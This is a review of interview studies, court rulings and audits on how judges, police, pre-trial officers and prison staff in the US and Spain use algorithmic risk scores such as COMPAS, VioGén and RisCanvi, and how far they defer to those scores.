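In *Uncertainty, risk and the use of algorithms in policy decisions*, Hartmann and Wenzelburger (2021) expected to find the same motive in Eau Claire County, Wisconsin. They interviewed six people at the county and state levels, including lawyers, officials and at least one judge. The county used a three-question screen called PROXY, which covers age, age at first arrest and number of earlier arrests. People who scored medium or high could then be assessed with COMPAS, a commercial tool with 137 questions.

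The researchers expected officials to like a score because it protects them from blame. Their second expectation drew on the economist Frank Knight's 1921 distinction between risk, where the odds are known, and uncertainty, where they are not. A judge deciding on release normally faces uncertainty, and a score seems to turn it into risk.

The interviewees often talked about uncertainty. One compared judging without a score to throwing darts, and said that the tools had brought "a level of certainty" to the analysis of a person. A score can't provide that certainty, since many high-risk labels are false alarms. Someone who treats a three-level score as certain is susceptible to automation bias, though a remark in an interview does not prove that the person relies too heavily on scores when ruling.

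Their account of what changed in practice is more valuable. Previously, the judge considered the sentence that the prosecutor and the defence had agreed on. Now the judge first asks "Was a COMPAS done?", and the lawyers need a good reason if it was not. Prosecutors had been reluctant to be lenient with people facing a first charge of delivering marijuana, because they couldn't tell the regular dealers from the rest. Once they saw low scores, they agreed to defer or reduce some of those charges. In other negotiations, a low score ruled out probation, which the two sides might once have argued over for months.

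If this is right, much of the score's influence in Eau Claire is on the bargain, and the judge approves a result that the score has already shaped. Figures for deferred agreements before and after COMPAS would test this claim, but the article gives none.

No interviewee in Eau Claire mentioned blame, but this is weak evidence that officials there don't think about it. Hartmann and Wenzelburger chose not to ask about blame directly because the subject is sensitive, and they concede that people may not have wanted to bring it up. Most interviewees had also helped decide whether and how to introduce the tools, in one of seven counties picked for a national programme, and people in that position tend to describe a reform by its merits. Judge Hall, by contrast, began his remark about justification with "If I'm being honest".

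### Judges who ignored the score

Angèle Christin, a communication scholar at Stanford, began fieldwork in 2015 in four criminal courts, three in the United States and one in France. According to Stanford News' *Stanford scholar analyzes responses to algorithms in journalism, criminal justice* (2017), she found that many judges and prosecutors did not use risk-scoring tools, and that many court employees doubted the tools' reliability because private companies had made some of them. A former prosecutor told her they would rather look at actual behaviour.

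Brayne and Christin (2020), in *Technologies of Crime Prediction*, compared the use of predictive software in a criminal court and a large city police department. Staff in both places resented the software, fearing it would devalue their experience and let managers watch them more closely. Some stalled, and some spoiled the data. Superiors pushed police officers to use the software, whereas legal professionals could ignore it without consequences.

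Pennsylvania provides a more extreme case, though at sentencing rather than bail. For *Ghosting the Machine*, Pruss (2023) interviewed 15 judges in five counties, as well as probation officers and sentencing commission staff, about a tool the state had introduced in July 2020. Only two of the judges regularly consulted the tool, and neither could remember it affecting a decision. Five judges called it useless or worthless.

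The tool's design explains much of this. The tool adds up points for age, sex, earlier convictions and similar facts to give a score from 0 to 18, but judges never see the score. If it is low or high, a box on the sentencing form reads "Additional Information", meaning the judge should consider ordering a pre-sentence report. If it is in the middle, the box reads "NA". An earlier version showed judges the score and how it compared with other offenders' scores. The commission removed both after years of public criticism, much of it about racial bias.

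The tool was meant to influence a choice that judges did not want to reconsider. Some judges ordered a report for every trial case, some only for serious ones and some almost never. Nearly half found the reports unhelpful, since in many counties a judge could learn the same things by talking to the defendant. A report can also take 60 days or more, and one judge refused to leave a defendant in jail for eight more weeks for the sake of a computer program.

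Many judges also knew little about the tool, whose training campaign had coincided with the start of the pandemic. Several asked Pruss to show them where the box was. One didn't believe that the county had such a tool and phoned a supervising judge during the interview to check. Another answered her questions while attending an online training session for judges.

Pruss argues that distrust of algorithms was not the main cause. Judges raised concerns about bias and about reducing a person to a number, and one said at the start that they had been elected "to be a judge, not a robot". But these concerns usually came up after she asked about further concerns, and most of the same judges wanted more data at sentencing. Four strongly supported other risk tools, but only one of the four claimed to consult this one regularly. This is a good argument that a general dislike of algorithms doesn't explain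 everything. It is less decisive against Brayne and Christin, because Pennsylvania's tool did not monitor judges, which gave them little reason for the fear of monitoring that Brayne and Christin identify. Pruss did find some of that fear in Philadelphia, where judges resented anything that limited their discretion.

Her term for all this, "professional resistance", is too broad. It fits a judge who has considered the box and rejected it, but not one who doesn't know where the box is. Anyone who wanted the tool to work would need to treat these two judges differently.

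Pruss discloses that she has campaigned against the use of such technology, and only 17% of the judges she approached agreed to talk. Her main finding does not depend on her reading of the interviews, though, because the commission's own analysis found no change in how often judges ordered reports after the tool came into use. Checking one kind of evidence against another on the same question is called triangulation. The interviews offer a possible explanation for the lack of change.

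### What happens to the score before the hearing

Judges who rely on risk scores depend on the people who produce them. Riley (2024), in *Overriding (In)justice*, interviewed 74 people, most of them officers and supervisors in pre-trial agencies. Twenty-six worked in 11 states. The other 48, including 16 public defenders, were in Virginia, where all the agencies use the same tool. Riley also shadowed officers and attended bail hearings in eight jurisdictions.

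Virginia's tool can't produce a score without an interview with the defendant in jail, which the officer depends on jail staff to arrange. Some officers suspected that jail staff reported refusals that had never happened, to avoid the work. A public defender told Riley that courts then hold the note about non-cooperation against the client, so a missing score can harm the client as much as a bad one.

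Officers interpret the questions on the standard form differently. Being employed improves a defendant's result, and one officer counted anyone who worked 20 hours a week, whether or not they paid tax on their earnings. A colleague in the same agency required 30 hours and did not count odd jobs. The manual's description of drug abuse includes treatment "in the past" without specifying a time limit. The PSA does not use an interview, but someone still has to decide which local offences count as violent, and counties in one state made different choices.

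Officers also adjust answers on purpose. When a defendant is on the border between two recommendations, one officer alters the entries on employment and drug use to see whether the recommendation changes. It usually doesn't. When it does, the officer sometimes lets the defendant benefit, if that seems legitimate.

Virginia also lets officers formally override the tool's recommendation by giving the court a written reason, but state guidelines limit overrides to 15% of recommendations. Officers can avoid this limit by describing aggravating or mitigating circumstances in the report without a formal override. The state questioned one officer about his frequent overrides but never punished him. Elsewhere, where there was no override policy, the head of pre-trial services brought cake to the judges' meetings and managed to add her supervisors' own narrative to the papers that judges read.

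Some officers overrode the tool out of concern for the defendant. One recommended jail for homeless heroin users because she thought they would die outside. Others did so to protect themselves. An officer who would not recommend release for anyone charged with rape explained that, if the person reoffended, people would say that the pre-trial office had let him go. The officer thought it better to override the computer and "let the judge override me". After prosecutors blamed staff for the tool's recommendations, one agency began to print a disclaimer on every report saying that the recommendation was automatic and not anyone's opinion.

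The asymmetry of blame therefore affects officers as well as judges. An officer could recommend detention and count on the judge to correct it, while a judge in the kind of hurry Brown describes accepts the recommendation as the product of a validated tool. The defendant would then stay in jail without either of them having decided that he should. Riley's interviews suggest this possibility, but she did not observe it because she did not follow individual cases from the agency to the ruling.

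Riley sorts these interventions by four features: whether a rule provides for them, whether they leave a record that identifies a particular officer, who can see them, and whether they break an explicit rule. A formal override records the officer's name and reason, but an altered answer about employment leaves no record, so the judge, the defence and any later researcher will take the result for the tool's own. Riley's officers clearly illustrate Brayne and Christin's conclusion that predictive tools move discretion to less visible parts of an organisation without removing it. Centralising the scoring reduces this hidden discretion but does not end it. Kentucky calculates its scores in state-run call centres, yet its officers still write reports on defendants that can steer a judge towards or away from the recommendation.

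### When judges defer and when they resist

Judges in these studies defer most readily when the score resolves a question they need resolved. Brown needed to know quickly whether a case would be contested, and the lawyers in Eau Claire needed a way to end an argument about probation. Pennsylvania's tool, by contrast, addressed a question that judges considered closed. Judges also welcome scores that support the rulings they already prefer, but this is agreement rather than deference.

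Other people's expectations also affect whether scores are used. In Eau Claire the lawyers had to explain a missing score to the judge, whereas in the court that Brayne and Christin describe, nobody asked. Judges also seem to trust scores more when they know the officers who prepare them. In Esthappan's South county, judges barely knew these officers and doubted the scores more than judges in counties with closer working relationships. Trust in the officer may be sensible, or it may mean that the judge checks the scores less.

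Judges seem to resist risk scores most when they know a fact that the score omits, as Garcia did, or when they see the tool as a limit on their authority. In Pruss's study, nine judges said unprompted that judges don't like being told what to do, but none thought this applied to themselves.

These accounts fit the modest average effects in court records fairly well. If judges heed only extreme scores, scores should have more influence near the top of the scale than overall, as they seem to have had in Dane County. If officials use a tool because others expect them to, its effect should fade as that pressure eases. Esthappan attributes the rise and fall of the tool's effect in Kentucky to administrators' initial support, which later weakened. Kentucky judges also became more lenient towards people whose low risk was already obvious, which is better explained by judges wanting protection from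 blame than by their needing information about risk.

The direction of overrides is harder to explain. If judges fear blame only for releases, they should override mostly towards detention. They did in Prince William County, Virginia, but in the south-eastern county that Bechtel and colleagues studied, nearly all departures were towards release. Staff there went beyond the official grid and recommended detention for most people. Based on Riley's research on officers, they may have been protecting themselves, which left judges to release people. This is a guess, since neither Riley nor Bechtel's team reports asking that county's staff.

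The good fit is also weaker evidence for selective use than it seems, because selective use can explain a small average effect, a zero average effect made up of shifts in opposite directions that cancel out, or a large effect in one group. It needs sharper tests, such as whether scores matter more late in a long session, or whether judges rely more on low scores when a victim objects to release.

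### What interviews cannot prove

Interviews cannot show how a judge would have ruled without the score. Garcia would almost certainly have detained the man with the extended magazine anyway, but for most hearings neither the judge nor the observer can know what the ruling would have been. Judge Hall could describe how he points to a low score when he faces a victim, but he may not know whether he would still release the person without one.

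The tool can also influence judges without their noticing. Pennsylvania's judges said they ignored it, but the words "Additional Information" appear only when a person's risk is low or high. One judge told Pruss that people know it is a risk tool and may wonder how dangerous the defendant is. If the words had this effect, judges who ignored the recommendation could still have become warier. Pruss's interviews can't rule this out, and the commission's count of reports ordered would not show it.

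Interviews also can't show how common a practice is. Esthappan's "many judges" and "several judges" come from a group of 27 who agreed to talk, in courts whose administrators had approved the research. Some Pennsylvania judges declined to be interviewed because they knew nothing about the tool, so Pruss probably overestimates how well judges know it. Riley heard from one officer who replays borderline scores, and nobody knows how many others do the same.

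Esthappan recommends analysing courtroom transcripts to link scores to rulings more precisely. Researchers could use them to count how often judges say "despite" and for which charges, which they can't do from interviews. But transcripts would record only the reasons judges give aloud, and Hall's remark about justification is a reason to treat those with caution. Asking judges to think aloud while reading a case file might capture their reasoning before they turn it into a public explanation, though judges who know someone is listening may still edit what they say.

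## Interviews, judgments and failed cases on protection orders

Most of the evidence on risk scores and protection orders is qualitative and comes from Spain. In 2021, Spanish judges received 37,270 requests for protection orders, granted 26,254 (70%) and refused 10,883. Martínez Garay's team cites these totals, but they do not separate cases by VioGén risk level, so the team interviewed judges and read appeal rulings. Legal scholars have also studied a case in which a judge cited a low police rating when refusing a woman an order, and her husband killed her a month later.

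### How a rating reaches the judge

Police fill in VioGén's first form when a woman reports violence or when they learn of it another way. Since 30 June 2025 they have worked under Ministerio del Interior's *Instrucción 1/2025* (2025), which introduced VioGén-2, a new version of the system. An officer, never the woman, marks each indicator "yes", "no" or "not known", and the formula then rates the risk as low, medium, high or extreme.

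Officers may raise the automatic risk level but not lower it, and they rarely raise it. In 2019 and 2020, men killed 20 partners or former partners who already had a police report on file. The judiciary's reviews of those killings mention only two cases in which an officer had raised the level.

The version that the Valencia team studied had 35 indicators in five groups, covering the violence so far, the man, the woman's vulnerability, any children and aggravating circumstances. Since 2019 a second formula has used 13 of those indicators to estimate the risk of lethal violence. When that risk is high, the system marks the case as one of "special relevance" and automatically raises a rating at the bottom of the scale to medium or high.

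The level sets the minimum protection police must give, and officers can add measures. The shares in the table below come from the Valencia team's counts of active cases in 2021, and the deadlines and measures come from the 2025 rules.

| Level | Share of active cases, 2021 | Next police review | Examples of police measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not appreciable | 45% | Level abolished in 2025 | |
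| Low | 42% | Within 60 days if court measures are in force, otherwise 90 | Asking the man to hand over any licensed weapons |
| Medium | 12% | Within 30 days | Occasional patrols at the woman's home and work |
| High | 0.8% | Within 7 days | Frequent random checks on the man's movements |
| Extreme | Under 0.1% | Within 72 hours | Permanent guard for the woman |

The judge and the prosecutor receive a report that lists every indicator with its answer, followed by the risk level. When applicable, the system adds a notice that the case could turn lethal, that children may be in danger, or that the man has a record of violence against other women. The notices on lethal risk and on children also include a recommendation that the court arrange a fuller assessment.

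Officers have up to 72 hours to revise the form, and only the last version goes into the file, so a judge can't tell whether the first answers produced a different risk level.

The rating could also influence, through the prosecutor, a judge who never looked at it, as in New Jersey's bail courts. When the risk is rated high, or medium in a case of special relevance, police must ask the prosecutor to have the man tracked electronically.

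After the first court decision, officers reassess the woman's risk with a second form. In most cases rated medium or above, they do this within 15 days, and then by the deadlines in the table. They send the new result to the judge and prosecutor only if the risk level has gone up, so a court that granted an order because of a high rating may never learn that the level has fallen unless someone asks.

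Judges' decisions also affect how police handle cases. While a protection order is in force, police normally keep the case active. If a judge refuses the order and the risk level is low, police can close the case after one more assessment and at least one contact with the woman. A finding that women with orders got more police attention than women without them would therefore partly reflect the judge's effect on the police.

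### The level that disappeared

Until 2025 the lowest rating was "no apreciado", meaning that the assessment had found no appreciable risk beyond that of the general population. The Ministerio del Interior abolished it because the name did not fit the outcomes. Some women with that rating suffered further attacks, a few of them serious. The lowest rating is now "low", which describes the risk of an average woman within the population of victims.

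The change removes a misleading phrase from the judge's file, but it also makes the lowest rating less informative, because most cases now receive it. If the ministry had simply merged the two bottom levels in 2021, 87% of active cases would have been rated low.

The ministry also states that VioGén-2 does not learn from its results and that its cut-offs stay fixed. Despite earlier plans to add AI, the version now in use is still a weighted checklist.

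### Nine judges in the Valencia region

Martínez Garay's team finished its study in November 2022 and published the Spanish edition in 2025. The researchers tried to obtain rulings from the courts of violence against women, the specialised courts that make the first decision on protection orders, but could not. So they interviewed nine of the 16 judges who run those courts in the Valencia region, along with two police officers, the heads of two forensic units and a worker at a victim support office.

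The judges largely agreed that they look at the VioGén level but do not treat it as binding or decisive. They said they consider it alongside both parties' statements, the man's criminal record, injury reports, witnesses, drug and alcohol use, mental illness and the support each party has. Most have court staff look up the case in VioGén. Two said they had opened the application themselves at some point, and one said they consult it in every case.

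The judges most valued VioGén for gathering the history of a case in one place. Those who gave it less weight thought it useful for colleagues new to the job. Their one reservation was that its information comes from the woman's statement. This is a good reason for caution, because a judge who has just heard the woman and then reads a high rating may count her account twice.

Like the answers in the American surveys, these answers are better evidence of how the judges work than of how much the risk level influences their decisions. For instance, if court staff look up the case and pass on the level, some judges may see it without the indicators that produced it, although the full report should be in the police file.

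The same judges said they had given VioGén little weight when deciding whether to suspend a suspect's visits to his children, but that a change in the law had altered their decisions. Before 2021 they seldom suspended visits. A law passed that June made suspension the default when there are well-founded signs that the children lived with the violence, and the judges said it had since become the norm. In September 2022 the Constitutional Court upheld a related provision of the same law, but held that judges must still give reasons for each suspension.

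### A second opinion from the same formula

A judge who doubts the police rating can ask a forensic doctor to assess the risk. The 2011 national protocol for these assessments recommended EPV-R, a scale for predicting severe partner violence that the Basque police use instead of VioGén. A new protocol in 2020 replaced EPV-R with VioGén's first form.

The doctor combines the form with other information, usually including an interview with the suspect, who seldom talks to the police. Doctors are also better able to recognise mental illness in either party, and a woman may remember more once the shock of the assault has passed. The two assessments can therefore differ, but the second now starts from the same formula as the first, so their agreement is less reassuring than agreement between two separate tools.

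Under the Interior Ministry's guide, forensic doctors are responsible for reducing false alarms. The Valencia team obtained data on the 117 forensic assessments made with the VioGén form between March 2021 and March 2022. The doctor rated the risk the same as the police in 45% of them, higher in 34% and lower in 21%. Judges imposed protective measures in all but six cases, and did so in most of those where the doctor found low risk or none.

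This is the closest the team came to figures on court orders by risk level. It suggests that the level made little difference to whether a judge acted in these cases, but the cases are not typical. The judges interviewed said they request an assessment when they have serious doubts about the pattern of violence, when the police rating is high or extreme, or when the violence is habitual. The data also do not show whether the judge had ordered the measures before the doctor reported.

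Judges rarely ask for this second opinion. The 117 assessments are few next to the more than 37,000 requests for orders in a year. The Justice Ministry counted 2,152 assessments of this type in all in 2019, which is still a small number. The judges blamed a shortage of doctors, but the heads of the forensic units in Valencia and Alicante told the team that they had enough staff for urgent assessments and that the main obstacle was that judges did not request them.

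Both could be partly right, since courts outside the provincial capitals have to send these cases to a unit in the capital. But distance and staffing can't be the whole explanation, because judges in the city of Valencia ask for an assessment only once every two or three months, even though the doctors are nearby. The team infers that judges do not think the assessments matter much, except in difficult cases.

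### What 104 appeal rulings contain

To see how judges write about VioGén, the team searched a legal database for the tool's name in rulings by provincial courts, which hear appeals against decisions on protective measures. They found 209 rulings in Spain outside Catalonia and the Basque Country. In 104 of them, the court discussed the risk level when deciding on measures. Almost all date from 2019 or later, although VioGén began in 2007.

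Most of these courts considered the risk level insufficient by itself. They looked for supporting statements, witnesses, injury reports or an expert's opinion, and they wanted evidence of the offence as well as of the danger. In one Madrid case, VioGén rated the risk as extreme, but the man and the woman contradicted each other, there was no other evidence, and the court ordered no protection.

The provincial court of Cádiz, by contrast, upheld stay-away orders even when the police rating was the only evidence so far, and even when the rating was low. It was more careful with pre-trial detention. Even when the risk was high, it thought detention unnecessary if a stay-away order with electronic monitoring could control the danger. The team found no ruling by any court that based detention on the VioGén level alone.

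The Cádiz approach is hard to classify as deference, because nearly every case would qualify for an order if a low rating were enough. The court may be treating the existence of a police assessment as a sign that the complaint is serious. The 2025 scale has no level below low, so the same reasoning would support an order in every case that police assess.

Two rulings from Málaga reject VioGén altogether, on the ground that it has no scientific support and cannot estimate risk. In a third Málaga case, a suspect asked the police to explain the high rating they had given him. The judge refused the request and the provincial court agreed, reasoning that the rating is only approximate and has no special value as evidence. The court also described the rating as the result of a questionnaire that the alleged victim answers. She does not fill in the form, though much of the information in it comes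 from her.

The Valencia team accepts that a rating does not prove that the man committed an offence. But it objects that he may have wanted the explanation to challenge restrictions based on the rating, and that refusing it would then breach his right to a fair hearing. A problem with the Málaga reasoning is that if courts officially give the rating no weight, they have no reason to let suspects examine it, and any influence it does have goes unchallenged.

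In three other rulings, the risk level affected which court would hear the case. A case normally goes to a judge where the woman lived at the time of the offence. Some women had fled to another town, and Andalusia's high court moved their cases there, citing a medium or high rating among its reasons. An agreement rate for protection orders would not measure this kind of influence.

The team warns that the 104 rulings are too few to represent the thousands of decisions that first-level judges make each year. Cádiz supplied 36 of them and Madrid 23, although Madrid has about six times the population. Judges in Cádiz may rely on VioGén more, or lawyers there may appeal more often. None of the rulings came from the Valencia region, where the team interviewed nine judges, so what those judges said can't be compared with what their own appeal courts wrote.

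First-level judges usually issued an order when the rating was extreme, though they also cited other evidence. This is weak evidence that the rating influenced them, because only 11 active cases in the country had an extreme rating in 2021, and the facts that lead to such a rating would alarm most judges anyway.

The team concluded that, as far as it could establish, courts were not generally using VioGén as a decisive factor. It expects use to grow, partly because judges are already free to consider the risk level. The recent dates of the rulings fit that expectation but do not prove it, since more appeals or more rulings in the database would produce the same pattern.

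### False alarms and false reassurance

The team bases its warning on VioGén's many false alarms. It considers them tolerable while they only bring the woman police protection, but not if judges use them to restrict the man.

A 2019 study by people involved in running VioGén followed 7,147 new reports for about ten months, and 14.3% of them led to a further report. Of the cases with a further report, 79% had been rated medium or above rather than at one of the two lowest levels, but so had 65% of the cases without one.

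| | New report | No new report |
|---|---|---|
| Rated medium, high or extreme | 113 | 557 |
| Rated not appreciable or low | 30 | 300 |

If judges issued an order automatically in every case rated medium or above, they would restrict 670 men, 557 of whom would not have been reported again. These figures illustrate the team's objection. Fewer than 557 of the restrictions would be needless, however, because police protection and existing orders must have prevented some attacks. The study's figures also imply that two-thirds of the women had a rating of medium or above, compared with 13% of active cases in 2021. Either the sample was unusual or the published description of the two groups is wrong, so the table is only a rough guide.

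One comparison suggests that protection prevents attacks. Violence recurred in 38.7% of 194 cases that police had closed without protecting the woman, despite finding some risk, against 13.6% of protected cases. The Valencia team takes this as evidence that VioGén works, but notes that the group is small. A bigger problem is that police had reopened these 194 cases because of a new report, so the women in the comparison group were already known to have had more trouble.

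The bottom row of the table concerns the opposite error, where the team's position is more open to dispute. The team argues that a low rating can be a good reason not to restrict the suspect, at least in the short term, because few women with low ratings report another attack. On the same figures, about one woman in eleven with a low or not appreciable rating made a new report within ten months, compared with one in seven overall. The estimated risk is lower for women with these ratings, but not by as much as a judge would expect from the phrase "not appreciable".

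The team trusts low ratings more than high ones, which protects suspects well. But when a judge refuses a protection order because of a low rating that turns out to be wrong, the harm falls on a particular woman, whereas in a prison it is spread thinly across the public.

### A woman killed after a refused order

The best-known Spanish case is of this kind. Del Pozo Pérez (2023), in *Actuaciones del Cuerpo Nacional de Policía en violencia de género*, quotes from the 30 September 2020 judgment of the National Court, which hears claims against the government. A woman had reported her husband to the Guardia Civil, the national force that polices rural areas, and asked for a protection order. VioGén rated the risk as low. The officers lowered the rating to "not appreciable" without further inquiry. Current rules would not allow them to lower it.

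A judge heard both spouses and refused a protection order, as the prosecutor had requested. In the ruling, the judge found no objective situation of risk because the two accounts conflicted, each spouse claimed to have been attacked and produced an injury report, the husband had no criminal record, and police officers had rated the risk as not appreciable. Nobody appealed, and the husband killed his wife a month later.

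The National Court held the Interior Ministry liable. It described a chain of conduct made up of the husband's direct act, the indirect act of the judge who refused the order, and the failure of the officers who saw no risk.

Del Pozo Pérez, a law lecturer who also teaches at the national police academy, reads the judgment as showing that the officers left vital facts off the form. The husband did have a record of violence against women. His wife was injured and he was not. The couple's children had been present, the woman had alleged sexual violence, and specialist staff at the town hall had already worked on her case. If the officers had included these facts, the rating would have been much more serious.

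She also concludes that the rating was "absolutely determinant" for the judge, and in practice the only ground for the refusal apart from the two statements. The quoted passage shows only that the rating was one of several reasons, and she herself reports that the judge was also wrong about the criminal record and the injuries. The prosecutor's request also favoured refusal, and such requests carry great weight in other courts. A judge with the same mistaken facts and no rating might have refused the order too.

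There is still a good argument for giving the rating a large share of the blame. The law requires both signs of an offence and an objective situation of risk. Conflicting accounts mainly affect whether the first requirement is met, while the police rating directly addresses the second. An uncertain judge could take "not appreciable" as an expert finding that the legal test was not met.

Commentators disagree about what went wrong. Estévez Mendoza, in *Inteligencia artificial y violencia contra las mujeres*, says the ministry paid compensation for a calculation error. Magro Servet (2021), in *La responsabilidad patrimonial del Estado por defectuoso control de la valoración*, blames poor control over the assessment. This fits the facts better because, as far as the quoted judgment shows, the formula worked as designed on incomplete answers, and its result was still more cautious than the officers'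 own.

For the same reason, the case is a poor example of automation bias, although Del Pozo Pérez uses it to warn against complete trust in algorithms. The officers overrode the algorithm, so if the judge deferred to anyone, it was to the police, whose opinion appeared in the file as a standard risk level. Del Pozo Pérez wants courts to treat the level as one indication among several and to stop refusing orders almost automatically when it is low, which would have helped here. She also wants the final decision reserved for a human, but that would have changed nothing, because humans had made every decision in the case.

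Whether a correct form would have saved the woman depends partly on the court. The Madrid judges who refused protection despite an extreme rating had only two conflicting accounts to go on. The woman's case also involved conflicting accounts, but there were injuries and a criminal record to help decide between them. A court in Cádiz might have granted an order even with the original low rating.

The case shows that a rating can appear among a judge's reasons and that relying on it can end in a death, but not how often that happens. Between 2007 and 2016, men killed 94 women about whom police already had a report. Police had rated the risk as not appreciable for 40 of them and low for 24. Most women in the system have low ratings, so most killings would occur among them even if the tool ranked risk well. The yearly rate of killings was about 0.01% at the lowest level and 0.32% at the high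 level, so a judge who treated a high rating as a prediction of murder would be wrong more than 99 times in 100.

Since then, judges have been seeing more of the higher ratings, with cases rated medium or above rising from about 6% of active cases in 2015 to 13% in 2021. The 2019 formula for lethal violence explains some of the rise. Public blame for the killings may have contributed too, because police, like the pre-trial officers Riley interviewed, have more to fear from a rating that proves too low than from one that proves too high. More high ratings also mean more false alarms in court files, which makes the Valencia team's warning about suspects' rights more pressing.

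### Facts that never reach the form

Every judge in this chain depends on what the woman says at the police station and how the officer interprets it. Martínez Garay's team interviewed two police officers, and both said that almost every item requires the officer's judgment, however well the guide defines it, giving jealousy and controlling behaviour as examples. Whether sex was forced can be just as contentious when a woman gave in because an earlier refusal had led to hours of abuse.

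Eticas, an organisation that published an outside audit of VioGén in 2022, interviewed 31 women who had gone through the system. The Valencia team reports that 80% of them described problems answering the questions. The sample is too small to represent the hundreds of thousands of women in the system, but their accounts match what the police, the forensic doctors and the victim support worker told the team about women who arrive frightened, ashamed or in shock. A judge who reads a "no" on the report can't tell whether something did not happen or the woman could not bring herself to mention it.

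Eticas also criticised VioGén for protecting too few women, since the great majority get one of the lowest ratings. The Valencia team doubts that this is the main problem, because moving more women up the scale would also add false alarms, but it agrees with Eticas that outsiders need to examine the tool. Most published studies of VioGén come from people who helped to design or run it, and the ministry has not released data that would let others check their results.

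The team's own analysis of public figures suggests that VioGén may underrate the risk to women born abroad. Relative to population, they appear in the system 2.45 times as often as women born in Spain at the lowest risk level, but 1.86 times as often at medium or above. Yet between 2015 and 2021, women born abroad were killed after an earlier report at about five times the per capita rate of women born in Spain. Part of that gap exists because a larger share of women born abroad are in the system. Among women in the system, the ratio is nearer two to one.

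The Interior Ministry replied that foreign women suffer less repeat violence after a first report, and sent the team data on 32,466 cases. The data showed new incidents for 18% of the Spanish women and 9% of the foreign women. The team suspects that many foreign women don't return to the police because they fear deportation, depend on the man for money or worry that he will lose his residence permit if they report him again. If so, both the tool and the data the ministry uses to judge it miss some of the violence against foreign women. The killings are better evidence because they come to light whether or not the woman went back to the police, but the numbers are small (41 women born abroad and 43 born in Spain).

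The team does not blame VioGén alone for those deaths, because only judges can issue protection orders or detain a suspect, and the judges interviewed said they gave the risk level limited weight. If judges come to rely on the level more, as the team expects, any error in how VioGén rates these women will also affect judges' decisions.

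## Prison records, staff interviews and judgments on prison leave

A judge deciding on a protection order may know the suspect only from a hearing and a police file. With prison leave, the staff who give the first opinion have often worked with the prisoner for months, but most of the people who review it have never met him. In Catalonia, where researchers have interviewed people at each stage, the risk score seems to matter least to the staff who know the prisoner and most to prosecutors.

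### From the treatment team to the provincial court

A treatment team, usually a lawyer, a psychologist, an educator and a social worker, works with the prisoner and reports on the request for leave. The prison board, chaired by the prison director, then votes. Pedrosa (2025), in *Las Juntas de Tratamiento en prisión*, reports that in some Catalan prisons the staff who handled the case present it to the board, while in others only the coordinators of each professional area take part. Where only the coordinators take part, perhaps nobody who votes has met the prisoner.

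In Catalonia, the central prison administration has to approve leaves under 48 hours. When a longer leave or a complaint about a refusal goes to the supervision judge, the prosecutor gives an opinion. Either the prisoner or the prosecutor can then appeal to the provincial court.

Among prisoners who had obtained leave, 56.5% later moved to an open regime or parole, compared with 10% of those who had not, according to figures from the criminologist Elena Larrauri quoted by Fanega, Fresneda Portillo and Beltrán Camacho (2024) in *Publicación del algoritmo penitenciario TVR*. Boards presumably grant leave to prisoners they already consider good candidates for an open regime or parole, so leave itself may explain only part of the gap.

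Catalan boards took 6,645 decisions on security grade and about 38,700 on leave in 2023, a combined average of about 872 a week. Pedrosa obtained these unpublished figures from the Catalan justice department. At five minutes each, the decisions would take about 73 hours of meetings a week across the region. Pedrosa doubts that boards can discuss so many cases properly, though he notes that some decisions concern the same person and that some need less thought than others. Boards also decide on transfers, treatment programmes and other matters not counted in the total.

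The law gives boards little guidance. For example, it lets them refuse leave because of "unfavourable qualitative variables" without explaining what those are. Long agendas and a vague legal test give boards good reason to rely on a risk score, but the workload doesn't prove that they do. Pedrosa also interviewed 18 board members in 2024 to study how they organise their work and agree on criteria, and how hierarchy and outside control affect them. Catalonia had just adopted a plan to move more prisoners into open regimes. Pedrosa understands that the administration was supervising boards' decisions on security grade more closely as a result, which put pressure on boards that was unrelated to risk scores.

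### Five risks and a hundred validators

RisCanvi assesses five risks: self-harm, violence inside prison, reoffending in general, violent reoffending, and breach of sentence, which includes failing to return from leave. The short version has 10 items and rates each risk low or high. The full version has 43 items and adds a medium level. Staff use the full version when the short one gives a high rating, and go straight to it for people convicted of violent offences. A result is valid for six months, and staff told researchers that a board will postpone a leave decision if the prisoner has no valid result.

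The 43 items include the prisoner's disciplinary record, drug use and earlier breaches of leave, but also lack of money, relatives' criminal records and promiscuous sexual behaviour. The psychologist is responsible for 14 items, the lawyer for 13, and the educator and the social worker for eight each. They write a short factual note on every item. A senior colleague called a validator then decides whether each risk factor is present, and a program calculates the risk levels. According to Dribia Data Research's *Informe Tiresias* (2024), an audit commissioned by the Catalan government, experts set the weights for three of the risks in 2010. The formulas for general reoffending and breach of sentence are logistic regressions from 2017.

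About 750 people work with RisCanvi every day, roughly a hundred of them as validators, according to AlgorithmWatch's *In Catalonia, the RisCanvi algorithm helps decide whether inmates are paroled*. Jordi Camps, head of the prison service's rehabilitation department, said in the article that the algorithm's result matches the validators' decision "in 95% of cases, if not more".

The 95% figure is how often Catalan prison staff confirmed the algorithm's risk level. It does not show how often boards proposed leave for people with low risk levels, or how often judges granted it. Nor does it measure how much the algorithm influenced staff. The procedure itself raises the rate of agreement, because the validator decides which risk factors are present and the level she then confirms already contains much of her own view.

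### Staff who disagree and leave the number alone

The best evidence on what explains the 95% comes from Alemán Aróstegui (2023), *El uso del RisCanvi en la toma de decisiones penitenciarias*. She carried out 20 interviews between June and October 2022. Ten were with staff at two prisons, and the others with prison service officials, judges, prosecutors and defence lawyers. She found most of the interviewees through her own contacts and does not present them as representative.

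The manual requires the team to meet and settle the risk factors together. Nine of the ten staff said that the validator settles them alone because nobody has time to meet. One of the two validators began her account by saying that this is not how it should be done. Both validators rarely have direct contact with the prisoners they assess. Staff complained that many items are ambiguous, and that a new team sometimes rewrites the previous team's notes because it interprets an item differently. Two of them said that people sometimes word a note to make the validator less likely to mark the factor as present.

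Officials in the rehabilitation department told Alemán Aróstegui that professional judgment always ranks above the risk tool's result, and that a team that disagrees with the result should agree on a different risk level and give reasons. All the prison staff interviewed said that the result sometimes does not match their view of a prisoner, often because it gives too much weight to facts that can never change, such as age at first offence. Yet most said that teams seldom or never change the level.

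One of the two validators said she regularly changes levels in both directions, for instance raising them for some sex offenders so that she can assign them to an intensive programme. When she disagrees with a result, she first rechecks the notes and risk factors to see whether revising the factors would change it, and overrides the level directly only if that fails. A case settled by revising the factors would presumably appear as a match in a count like Camps's. The other validator rarely changes a level and has only ever raised one.

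Staff who disagree with a high risk level can still recommend leave. They argue for it in their report without changing the level. Some said they already had too much paperwork, or saw no reason to change a result if they had filled in the form correctly. Alemán Aróstegui thinks lowering a level is also harder for staff because it means contradicting a figure that looks scientific, and they could be blamed for that if the prisoner reoffends.

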